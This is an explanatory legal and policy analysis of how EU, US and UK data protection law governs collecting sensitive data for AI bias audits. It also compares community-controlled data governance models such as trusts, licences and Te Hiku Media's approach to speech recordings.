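A hospital with too few records from group B can try to recruit more patients from B. EU law generally allows this and will soon require something close to it for many AI systems. The law is much stricter about whether the hospital may also record which patients belong to an ethnic minority.

### Enough data, but not of every kind

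Article 5 of the GDPR limits how much personal data an organisation may hold, but it also requires the data to be "adequate". The hospital can therefore argue that it needs more records from B for a model meant to serve B. Article 9 bans the use of special category data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, medical care, research, or a substantial public interest recognised in legislation.

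A need for adequate data is not one of the exceptions. A hospital may qualify under those for medical care or research, but an employer that wants to check its hiring software for ethnic bias will find it harder to qualify. It could ask applicants for consent, but people who fear being rejected if they refuse cannot consent freely.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, encourages developers to collect more data. Article 10 applies to "high-risk" systems, which include hiring software and many medical devices. Their training and test data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as complete as possible for the system's purpose. Developers must look for gaps in the data and for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination. They must take steps to prevent and reduce those biases. Article 13 requires the instructions for a high-risk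 system to report its performance for specific groups, where appropriate.

Neither article sets a maximum gap between groups, and "representative" is ambiguous. It could mean that the data must match the make-up of the population. The law would then favour proportional sampling, which served B much worse than equal sampling in the earlier worked example. But Article 10 also requires the data to have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system will be used, which supports reading it as allowing developers to over-sample B.

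Data minimisation can still work against a small group when developers gather text from the web. *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of EU data protection regulators, suggests filtering out certain categories of data and avoiding websites that regularly contain them. A developer who avoided every forum about disability or sexuality would protect the people who write there, but the resulting model might learn less about how they write and what they need.

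The penalties also favour caution. The maximum fine for breaching Article 9 of the GDPR is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for failing to meet the AI Act's data requirements is €15 million or 3%.

### A permission to look for bias

Article 10(5) of the original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use special category data to find and correct bias. A provider develops an AI system and markets it or puts it into use under its own name, while a deployer is an organisation that uses one. On 27 July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 replaced Article 10(5) with Article 4a, which extended the permission to many more organisations. The law firm Osborne Clarke marks up the regulation's changes in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

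Paragraph 1 of Article 4a allows providers of high-risk systems to "exceptionally" process special category data to the extent "strictly necessary" for the bias checks in Article 10. Paragraph 2 extends this permission, under the same test and conditions, to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models, but they may look only for biases likely to affect health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. A film service would therefore struggle to justify collecting its users' ethnicity just to find out whether some of them get less interesting recommendations.

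Paragraph 2 also states that it creates no obligation to look for bias, so organisations can choose whether to check their systems unless another law requires them to.

The legislators explain the extension in the recitals to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They consider detecting and correcting bias a substantial public interest because it protects people from discrimination. Deployers can introduce bias by the way they use a system, and systems outside the high-risk category can do serious harm. The recitals give the example of software that scores applications for public permits or licences, which could shut some groups out of a public service.

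The same regulation delayed the high-risk duties, including those in Article 10. For stand-alone systems such as hiring software, they now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which would probably include the hospital's disease model, they apply from 2 August 2028. The legislators attribute the delay to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. They made the permission available earlier so that providers could prepare.

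A system that is on the market before the relevant date can also avoid the duties until its design changes significantly. In *The AI Omnibus* (2026), European Digital Rights (EDRi) and eight other civil society organisations argue that this encourages companies to launch early. Anti-discrimination law still applies in the meantime. An employer whose software puts an ethnic group at an unjustified disadvantage can breach the EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000, whether or not the employer has tested it.

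### Checking a hiring tool for ethnic bias

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applications. It wants to know whether the software rejects suitable applicants from B more often than suitable applicants from A. Article 4a(1) sets six conditions, and the company has to meet all of them:

| Condition | What it could mean for the company |
|---|---|
| (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | Test made-up applications first and work out what they miss |
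| (b) Technical limits on re-use, and state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation | Store ethnicity apart from names and keep it out of the ranking software |
| (c) Strict, documented control of access | Let a few authorised staff see the data, under a duty of confidentiality |
| (d) No transfer to other parties, and no access by them | Keep the ethnic data inside the company |
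| (e) Deletion once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | Set an end date, and delete sooner if the correction works |
| (f) Written reasons in the company's data protection records | Explain why the ethnic data were strictly necessary and other data would not do |

Under condition (a), the company could submit pairs of made-up applications that are identical except for the name, with one name typical of A and the other typical of B. This would show whether the name affects the ranking without using anyone's personal data. But it would not show whether the software undervalues qualifications that are more common among real applicants from B. The company could give this limitation as its reason for using real data.

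Guessing applicants' ethnicity from their names probably doesn't avoid Article 4a. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that data that indirectly reveal a sensitive trait can count as special category data. The company would need the same legal permission as if it had collected ethnicity directly, and its labels would be less accurate.

Strict necessity should also limit how many people the company asks. Suppose B makes up 5% of suitable applicants. By the usual statistical standards, the company needs about 8,300 suitable applicants, including about 415 from B, to detect a gap between wrongful rejection rates of 15% and 10%. It needs only about 1,300 to detect a gap between 25% and 10%. The smaller the gap it wants to detect, the more ethnic data it can call strictly necessary. Article 4a does not specify the size of gap a company should look for, and it does not oblige applicants to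 answer.

The conditions also affect how the company can correct a bias. To use a separate threshold or model for each group, the company would need to know every applicant's ethnicity for as long as it used the software. That is hard to reconcile with an exceptional permission that requires it to eventually delete the data, and judging applicants differently because of their ethnicity would probably be direct discrimination. Retraining the model on better data, or removing a misleading attribute, fits the law more easily.

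Sex and age are not special category data, so the company can compare women with men, or older applicants with younger ones, under the ordinary rules of the GDPR, without relying on Article 4a. Disability usually counts as health data, so an audit for disabled applicants needs Article 4a, as does an audit for women from an ethnic minority. Because audits by sex and age are much easier to justify, companies may do only those.

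### Deleting data and checking again

Condition (e) is written as if a corrected bias will not return, but the company will probably retrain its model, and the people who apply will change. Article 4a(2) even mentions systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, where a corrected bias is most likely to return.

Deletion can also increase the number of people who have to disclose their ethnicity. If the company tests its software once a year and deletes the ethnic data each time, it will have to ask roughly 41,500 suitable applicants for their ethnicity over five years. If it could keep the first 8,300 records as a test set, it could test each new version of the model on them and ask nobody else. But the old records would become less typical of current applicants, and the company would have to protect them for longer. France's CNIL accepts longer storage of training data for some audits,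 but its general guidance can't override a specific duty to delete.

The company could define the task as one continuous programme of detection and correction, and set a retention period of several years. This reading is possible because correcting a bias includes checking that the correction worked. But if the chance that a new version might be biased were reason enough to keep the data, the company could keep it indefinitely, and the deletion rule would have very little effect. A safer approach is to keep only the error rates for each group, which are anonymous if the groups are large enough, and to collect a new sample when the model or the applicants change substantially.

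### Who may see the data?

The ban on access by other parties protects people whose ethnicity data could otherwise circulate among data brokers, clients and consultants, but it also makes outside scrutiny harder. Read literally, condition (d) would stop an independent auditor from opening the file, and it might even stop the company from storing it with a cloud provider.

"Other parties" in Article 4a more plausibly has the narrower meaning of "third parties" in the GDPR, which excludes processors, who handle data only on an organisation's instructions. On that reading, an auditor working as a processor could have access. But Article 4a doesn't use the GDPR's term, so a cautious company might instead let the auditor write the code, run it internally and hand over only the totals for each group.

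Condition (d) may also favour audits that people trust less. In the European survey by He and colleagues described earlier, job seekers preferred audits by a regulator or auditing agency to audits by the software's developer, and preferred encrypted data to be split between organisations. LinkedIn's system, which separates two teams within one company, seems to fit Article 4a more easily than a system that sends part of the data to a research centre.

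A small employer may have too few applicants to detect a difference between groups. One with 500 suitable applicants a year would have about 25 from B, and only about a one in ten chance of detecting the difference between rejection rates of 10% and 15%. The software company serves many employers, but they may not be able to send it their applicants' ethnicity. Each employer could instead count how many suitable applicants from each group the software rejected, and send only those counts. Seventeen such employers would together have enough applicants from B. Very small counts can still identify someone, however.

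Article 4a gives communities no right to run an audit or to see the data behind one. A trade union or a minority association could still ask applicants to donate their own data with explicit consent, and the GDPR lets people request copies of the data an employer holds about them. Such an audit does not need the company's permission, but it has the usual weakness of relying on volunteers.

### What regulators and campaigners objected to

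The European Commission's original proposal, from November 2025, was looser than the final law. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, supported the extension in principle. They accepted that using sensitive data carries risks but thought that undetected bias might put more people at risk. They also asked for several changes, and the legislators made most of them:

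| Request in January 2026 | Final law in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Require strict necessity from everyone, instead of "necessary" or "necessary and proportionate" | Requires strict necessity from everyone |
| Limit the wider permission to the kinds of bias covered by Article 10 | Lists the same kinds of bias |
| For systems that are not high-risk, allow the data only where the possible harm is sufficiently serious | Adds no separate test of seriousness |
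| Give examples of such systems | Gives the example of permits and licences |
| State clearly whether the new rule creates a duty | States that it does not |

EDRi and its co-signatories still wanted the European Parliament to reject the regulation. They argue that Article 4a will make the use of sensitive data in AI development normal rather than exceptional, and that pseudonymisation protects people poorly when records contain many details. Experiments by Ganesh and colleagues lend some support to the second point, because an attacker could match people to records even with most of the data removed. But pseudonymisation is only one of the required safeguards.

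EDRi also warns of a gap in oversight, because most of the AI Act's requirements don't apply to systems outside the high-risk category. The EDPB and EDPS maintain that data protection authorities would be the main supervisors of any processing under Article 4a, with the GDPR applying in full. So the authorities have the legal power to intervene, but they may not know which companies are doing this processing, because condition (f) requires a company to record its reasons but not to publish them or notify anyone.

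The European Disability Forum (EDF) is more concerned about who benefits. In *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal* (June 2026), it objects that organisations can use people's sensitive data without their consent and will often judge for themselves how much they need. It fears that this permission "risks turning inclusion into extraction". A developer could use recordings of sign language or atypical speech to improve a product without paying the people recorded or giving them a say. The briefing also cites more than 80 organisations and experts who wanted the law to exclude children's data, which the final text does not do.

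EDF is right that Article 4a does not require consent. But people keep their other rights under the GDPR. In many cases these include a right to object, which an organisation can override only for compelling reasons. EDF's objection is stronger on developers' duties, because it wanted stricter obligations and, for most systems, the law instead gave developers an option they can ignore.

EDF also criticises a change to the role of equality bodies, the public authorities that deal with discrimination. The original AI Act let them ask companies directly for documents about high-risk systems. They must now send requests under that rule through the market surveillance authority, whose expertise is mainly technical. The European Parliament and Council of the EU specify that this authority must respond without undue delay, and that equality bodies keep any powers they have under other laws.

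Companies still lack official guidance on many of these questions. In June 2026, Roccia reported in *A view from Brussels* that the Commission and the EDPB were preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together, including on bias detection, and might adopt a final version by the end of the year. It would help if the guidelines clarified what "other parties" means.

A separate proposal would amend the GDPR. It includes an exception for sensitive data that end up in AI training sets incidentally, for instance when a developer scrapes the web and cannot reasonably remove every mention of someone's illness. In February 2026, the EDPB and EDPS welcomed the aim but asked for a clearer scope and stronger safeguards. The exception would do little for fairness audits, which need reliable group labels collected on purpose.

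The proposal is not yet law. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council wants to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data and will now negotiate the final text with Parliament.

### California, Maryland and the United Kingdom

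California's privacy law requires a business's collection and use of personal information to be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to its purpose. Under the regulations, this depends on the minimum information needed to achieve the purpose, the harm the collection might do and the safeguards the business has added. The law treats ethnicity as sensitive information but, unlike the GDPR, does not ban its use by default. People can instead tell a business to limit some uses of it. The law covers job applicants as well as customers.

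California's employment rules also give employers a reason to test their automated systems for bias. Since October 2025, when someone claims that such a system discriminated against them, courts can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. Employers must also keep data from these systems for at least four years, whereas Article 4a may require a European company to delete its ethnic data within months.

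Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act, which took effect in October 2025, is stricter. It allows a business to collect or use sensitive data only if this is strictly necessary to provide a product or service that the consumer has requested, even if the consumer consents. Someone who signs up for a voice assistant has requested one that understands them, but probably has not requested a study of its error rates by ethnicity.

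The Maryland act's exception for "self-testing to prevent or mitigate unlawful discrimination" applies to its ban on using data in a discriminatory way, not to its rule on sensitive data. A company could argue that legislators would not have protected self-testing in one clause and made it impossible in another. It could also argue that an assistant that fails a whole ethnic group is not the service its users requested. Both arguments are reasonable, but a cautious company might not want to rely on them. The act does not cover people as employees or job applicants, so it would not apply to the hiring tool.

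The United Kingdom's Data Protection Act 2018 gives a broader permission. It lets organisations use data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation where necessary to monitor equality of opportunity or treatment between groups. They may not use the data to make decisions about particular people, or in ways likely to cause substantial damage or distress. Anyone can give an organisation written notice to stop using their data for this purpose.

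Unlike Article 4a, the British permission treats monitoring as a continuing activity, does not require deletion as soon as a bias has been corrected, and contains no special ban on access by other parties. It also lets each person opt out, which Article 4a does not, although opting out can bias an audit in the same way as refusing to take part.

The UK's ICO applied these rules to hiring when it audited providers of AI recruitment tools in 2024. It found that some guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity from their names, often without telling them, and judged such guesses too inaccurate for monitoring bias.

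The regulator, now called the Information Commission, published expectations for developers of generative AI on 8 October 2026. In *Mind the gap*, the lawyer Jameson compares them with EU guidance and finds broad agreement, but some differences over documentation and special category data.

### When does anyone have to ask the people affected?

Article 35 of the GDPR contains the most general duty to consult. An organisation planning high-risk processing must assess its effects on people beforehand and, "where appropriate", seek the views of those people or their representatives. The UK has kept this rule. Large-scale use of special category data requires an assessment, so a company that collects data on the ethnicity of thousands of applicants would normally need one. But the company decides whether consultation is appropriate, may weigh its commercial interests, and does not have to follow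 the advice it receives.

The AI Act requires less consultation. Before employers use a high-risk system at work, they must inform the affected workers and their representatives, but the Act does not require them to ask for workers' views. Public bodies and some companies must also assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights, and identify the groups likely to be affected. The Act's recitals suggest involving representatives of those groups but do not require it. Article 4a itself does not require consultation, so a company can decide which ethnic groups to compare, and how large a gap matters, without speaking to anyone in those groups.

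California's privacy regulations similarly allow businesses to involve consumers in a risk assessment but do not oblige them to.

Workers on digital platforms have a firmer right to be consulted, because the EU's Platform Work Directive omits the words "where appropriate". It requires companies such as delivery apps to seek the views of workers and their representatives when assessing how automated monitoring and decision systems use personal data, and to give the finished assessment to the workers' representatives. Member states had to put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026.

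German employment law requires more than consultation. An employer needs the agreement of its works council, which employees elect to represent them, to adopt guidelines for selecting new staff, including guidelines that AI helps to draw up. The council could make its agreement conditional on regular checks for ethnic bias. However, it represents existing employees, not the applicants whose ethnicity the company would record.

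## Who should decide the trade-offs, and how have proposals for shared control fared?

A German works council can block an employer's guidelines for selecting staff, but few other groups have such power. In *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, Kaminski and Malgieri (2025) examined laws and proposals in Europe and the United States that invite affected people to comment on data and AI systems. They knew of none that required a company or agency to adopt the recommendations it received.

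Proposals for sharing control differ in who decides, at what stage, and whether that person or group can refuse. They contain much less about how sharing control affects accuracy for the group concerned.

### From being informed to being in charge

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, drew on more than 100 case studies for *Participatory data stewardship* (2021), which sets out five levels of power. An organisation can inform people about what it does with data, consult them, involve them as advisers, collaborate with them, or empower them to make the decisions.

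Advice sometimes influences decisions even when the people giving it have no right to refuse. The Danish Board of Technology brought citizens together with experts to report to parliament on new technologies. The citizens recommended that the government not fund food irradiation or genetic modification, and parliament endorsed both recommendations. But the board's influence depended on the politicians it advised, and a law abolished the board in 2011.

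A project can also look more participatory than it is. The institute lists UK Biobank, which holds samples and health data from 500,000 volunteers, as an example of collaboration. Volunteers choose whether to join and can withdraw, but the institute does not describe them having a say in who gets access. The institute also notes that biobanks tend to have too few people from minorities, so letting each person choose does not ensure that a model will work for every group.

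A common objection is that consultation can serve as cover for a decision already made. Drawing on principles from British court cases, the institute says that consultation should take place while the proposal can still change, give people enough information and time, and show how their responses affected the decision. The public body Waterfront Toronto chose Sidewalk Labs, a Google affiliate, as its partner for a new district full of sensors. A later proposal for a "civic data trust" failed to reassure residents, and Sidewalk Labs abandoned the project. The institute suggests that Waterfront Toronto should have asked people what they expected before it entered the partnership.

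### Sharing control of a fairness audit

*Participatory and Inclusive Demographic Data Guidelines* applies similar ideas to the data that organisations collect for fairness audits. McCullough and Villeneuve wrote it for Partnership on AI with a working group from companies, universities, government and civil society. Under the guidelines, organisations should agree on a definition of fairness with the people concerned, let them describe their own identities, obtain time-limited consent, and collect no more data than the audit needs.

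The minimum requirements transfer little power. A team planning an audit can meet them by learning about a community's views from published research or go-betweens. McCullough and Villeneuve recommend but do not require that communities have a way to contest whether a system should exist, and that developers withdraw a system whose bias they cannot fix.

McCullough and Villeneuve acknowledge in the guidelines that letting people describe themselves and asking for strong consent take more time and can produce a sample too small for some analyses. If an audit needs 680 people from a group and only a quarter of those approached agree, the organisation has to approach 2,720. They suggest outreach to groups that consent less often, and interviews with groups too small for statistics. An organisation can learn from interviews that a system fails people, but not how often it does.

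Participation also takes work, often unpaid. Sloane, Moss and colleagues made this criticism in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) and warned that companies could use participation to make a harmful system look legitimate. McCullough and Villeneuve accept that all participation is labour and recommend paying people with relevant experience as members of the development team.

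People who depend on a company's payments may hesitate to oppose it, so Kaminski and Malgieri favour public funding, perhaps from fines on large technology companies or a special tax. Payment also leaves open who controls the result. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues spent eight months at Tattle, the Indian organisation that builds online safety datasets, helping to develop principles for both pay and collective governance.

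### A legal power to object

Kaminski and Malgieri would give affected groups more power through legislation. One option is a veto over a system's use. Under a weaker option, a company could overrule a group but would have to report the objection to a regulator. They also propose a group right to contest systems already in use. If enough people challenged a voice assistant, for example, the company might have to reassess the assistant's risks or redesign it, and a regulator might order a recall.

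A group can use these powers well only if it knows how the system performs. Kaminski and Malgieri suggest that regulators could share companies' fairness results, including error rates for each group, with the groups themselves. A community would then not need to build its own dataset to find out that an assistant fails its members.

American cities have tried a milder form of shared control, in which community boards advise the police on body cameras, facial recognition and other surveillance technology. Their advice is rarely binding, and Kaminski and Malgieri cite a national study that found many such boards to be of doubtful use. Stronger powers have risks too, since well-funded groups could capture the process and push out more vulnerable ones. And if every company consults the same few associations about every product, the associations' members will tire of it. Kaminski and Malgieri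 would reduce that burden by involving groups more in general policy, so that the groups don't have to argue the same point about each new system.

### Trusts and cooperatives

A community can also hold its data collectively and negotiate with companies as one body. In a data trust, a trustee manages the data and must act in the interests of the people the data is about. In a data cooperative, members pool their data and decide together who may use it.

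The law limits what a trustee can do. According to *Terms of Care*, people cannot currently transfer some of their GDPR rights to a trustee, including the rights to erase their data and move it elsewhere. Cooperatives have more trouble with money because they cannot sell shares to outside investors, and the Ada Lovelace Institute expects them to need grants or government support. They also require a lot from their members, which puts off people with little time or knowledge of the rules. A cooperative may therefore give its members real power but have too few of them to represent the community or train a good model.

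Salus Coop, a health data cooperative founded in Barcelona in 2017, developed its licence with members of the public. The licence allows only health research led by bodies such as universities, public institutions and foundations. Researchers must share their results free of charge and use anonymised data, and donors can change or cancel access at any time.

The last two conditions are hard to combine. If a researcher's copy is truly anonymous, nobody can find and delete one donor's record, so cancelling can only stop future use. The licence also keeps the data away from companies that might build the tools members' doctors use.

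### Three disability organisations write their own licences

A licence is a cheaper form of control, because a small organisation can attach one to a dataset on an existing platform. *Terms of Care* (November 2026) describes how three disability organisations wrote licences for the sets of 400 photographs they had made to improve AI-generated images. The researchers were from Columbia University, Georgia Tech and Microsoft Research, and the project paid the organisations for their time.

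The researchers first spent about 90 minutes interviewing each organisation's project lead about how the organisation made decisions. Formal rules explained only part of the process. At a Kenyan organisation for people with visual impairments, a contractor had once bypassed the staff and contacted families about children's data. The organisation responded with compulsory training on the rights of children and disabled people. At an organisation for people with dwarfism in the United States, the board votes on major decisions, but long-standing members have extra influence. Its conference committee had moved registration data to a system the board could not access.

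In the other organisation, members usually consented in large WhatsApp groups to share data for jobs or training. The lead described a culture of trust and openness, but a member who wanted to refuse would have had to do so in front of the group.

All three leads then attended a 90-minute webinar on copyright, licences and data platforms. Finally, each spent an hour with a researcher building a licence from a worksheet. They started from one of two standard Creative Commons licences, either CC0, which lets anyone use the data for anything, or CC BY-SA, which requires users to credit the source and share any adapted version on the same terms. The leads then added their own clauses on credit, permitted and forbidden uses, and community values.

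All three chose CC BY-SA, which they associated with community ownership, but they added very different conditions:

| Organisation | Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| People with visual impairments, Kenya | Research, AI training and testing, accessibility, socially beneficial products | Changing the photographs, surveillance, pornography, defamation, use without credit |
| Organisation that uses WhatsApp groups | Media, research, education, AI development, and possibly commercial use | Surveillance, policing and military uses, stigmatising content, discriminatory profiling, re-identification |
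| People with dwarfism, United States | Fair representation of disability and diversity | Use by the media or for-profit companies, any pharmaceutical use, entertainment such as wrestling and circuses |

Past harms explain many of these choices. The Kenyan lead had seen people turn pictures of disabled people into jokes, and opposed putting the photographs on social media, especially those of children. The American organisation had long refused requests to help market treatments for dwarfism. Its licence states that "we do not wish to be altered or changed".

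Some of the added clauses contradict the CC BY-SA licence, which allows people to adapt the data and use them commercially. The Kenyan organisation forbids changes, and the American one forbids use by companies. A developer who saw only the label "CC BY-SA" could break either organisation's terms without knowing it. The Kenyan licence allows AI training, but developers normally crop and resize photographs first, and it is unclear whether the ban on changes covers this.

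The organisations had more control over the terms of release than over whether to release anything. The project had asked them to publish their datasets openly, and both starting licences were open. The American lead kept returning to whether the organisation could approve each use individually, which would have given it a firmer power to refuse than a list of forbidden uses.

### Who will enforce the terms?

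The leads doubted that users would obey the licences. The Kenyan lead asked whether the terms were "just suggestions", and whether the organisation or Hugging Face, a platform that hosts datasets, would check for violations. The American lead took some comfort in knowing that people on Hugging Face were used to licences.

The researchers acknowledge that a licence provides no monitoring and no money to pursue violations, which may happen in another country. They want platforms to log access, accept requests to take data down, and work with organisations that could help with enforcement. *Terms of Care* did not track the datasets after the organisations wrote their licences. A copyright licence binds only people who need the owner's permission, so a clause against training may have no effect where the law lets companies train on published photographs without permission.

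Weak enforcement worsens the drawbacks of the American organisation's ban on companies. Companies make many of the most widely used image generators. Because companies that ignore the licence can still use the photographs, the ban mainly restricts those that respect it, the developers the organisation has least reason to fear.

### Who speaks for the community?

In each organisation, one project lead made the final decisions about the licence. Two of the three leads belonged to the disability community they represented. The leads knew their organisations well, but some members might disagree with them. The American licence rules out medical research, for example, though some people with dwarfism may want research into related health problems. Disagreements in that organisation had already turned bitter when it expressed support for Black Lives Matter. Members filed complaints, and the organisation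 put some people on probation and cut ties with a supplier.

Kaminski and Malgieri describe a related danger called elite capture, in which the most privileged members of a marginalised group speak for everyone else. They discuss several remedies, such as choosing representatives by a process like jury selection and repeatedly asking who is missing. They respond to the problem of disagreement by arguing that participation should be a dialogue that builds a joint decision, not merely a survey of opinions. That may work for designing an audit, but it helps less when a community is evenly split over whether to publish its data.

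*Terms of Care* acknowledges that later work should include wider deliberation among members. Its licence is designed so that communities can revise it. A revision can bind future users, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

### Keeping control of a language

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, keeps much tighter control of its recordings than an open licence allows. In 2018, it ran a campaign in which people recorded about 300 hours of te reo Māori, the Māori language, in ten days. It did not publish the recordings but used them to build its own speech recognition. Its licence is based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, and limits access to uses that benefit Māori.

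Te Hiku can refuse requests for its own recordings, but it cannot control every recording of te reo Māori. OpenAI trained its speech model Whisper on audio from the web, including some in te reo Māori. So restricting a dataset does not necessarily keep a language out of widely used models, because companies may train on other recordings that the community has neither chosen nor checked.

The Esethu Framework (2025), from a group of African researchers, aims to turn control of data into income. Its licence favours African users and charges outside companies for commercial use, and the proceeds go towards collecting more data. The researchers tried the framework on a dataset of read speech in isiXhosa, a South African language, and used the recordings to train speech recognition models. This showed that the data were useful but did not test whether companies would pay enough to fund further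 recordings.

Nobody seems to have directly measured how much such restrictions reduce a model's accuracy for a community. The closest evidence comes from the open WAXAL recordings of African languages, which more than halved Whisper's average error rate when used for training. If those communities had withheld their recordings, that improvement would have required similar data from elsewhere. The loss should be smaller for a language that already has hundreds of hours of open speech recordings.

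### Choosing between two speech datasets

A community association might have to choose between recording 50 hours of speech and approving every use, or collecting 250 hours and publishing them. In the South African experiments by Marivate and colleagues, the average word error rate was 26.9% with 50 hours of speech and 17.9% with 250 hours.

Suppose also that members do 80% of their dictation with a large company's assistant and 20% with the association's own system. The company's assistant gets 60% of their words wrong, but it becomes as accurate as the association's system if the company trains it on the community's recordings. The 60% and 80% are invented.

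| Choice | Error, association's system | Error, company's assistant | Average error for members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hours, company has no access | 26.9% | 60% | 53.4% |
| 50 hours, company has access on agreed terms | 26.9% | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| 250 hours published, company ignores them | 17.9% | 60% | 51.6% |
| 250 hours published, company uses them | 17.9% | 17.9% | 17.9% |

In this example, the company's access to the dataset matters much more than the dataset's size. Letting the company use the smaller dataset lowers the average error by 26.5 points, while collecting five times as much speech lowers it by less than 2 points if the company ignores the data.

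The proposals would lead the association in different directions:

| Approach | Who decides, and when | Power to refuse | What the association would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stewardship at the "empower" level | Members, from planning onwards | Full | Let members compare both plans before recording starts; they could choose either |
| Demographic data guidelines | Mainly the developer, with advice from speakers throughout | Each speaker can refuse to take part | Supply a small test set; the assistant stays at 60% until the company fixes it |
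| Legal rights for groups | The company or regulator, before and after launch | A veto or right to contest, if legislators create one | Contest the 60% error, whichever plan it chooses |
| Data trust | Trustees, at each request | Full, within their duty to members | Grant access on conditions; 26.9% if the company accepts |
| Cooperative with terms like Salus Coop's | Members, when they set the terms | Full | Exclude the company; 53.4% |
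| Open licence with added clauses | The association's lead, before publication | Weak after publication | Publish the 250 hours with a list of forbidden uses; 17.9% if the licence allows companies and this one trains on the data |
| Esethu licence | The dataset's makers, when they license it | They can refuse companies that won't pay | Charge the company and record more speech; 26.9% at first, then lower |
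| Te Hiku Media's approach | A community organisation, at each request | Full over its own recordings | Build its own system; 53.4% if it turns the company away |

Granting access on agreed terms looks best for a community that worries about misuse, but it only works if the company wants the data. The company may not bother to negotiate over 50 hours of recordings in a language that few customers speak. Publishing the recordings makes access easier, though the company might still ignore them. A legal right to contest the assistant's errors would strengthen the association's position by giving the company a reason to negotiate.

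The association also has good reason to start with the restricted plan and offer the company access, because it can publish the dataset later but can't recall it once published. This holds only if members don't have to put up with the 60% error for years while the two sides talk.

If members cannot agree, the association could collect 250 hours of recordings and publish only those whose speakers consent. If speakers of 40% of the recordings refused, 150 hours would remain. In the South African experiments, 150 hours gave an average error of 19.6%, only 1.7 points higher than with 250 hours. The error could rise much more for some people if most of those who refused were older or spoke the same dialect, so the association should check who is missing before it publishes.
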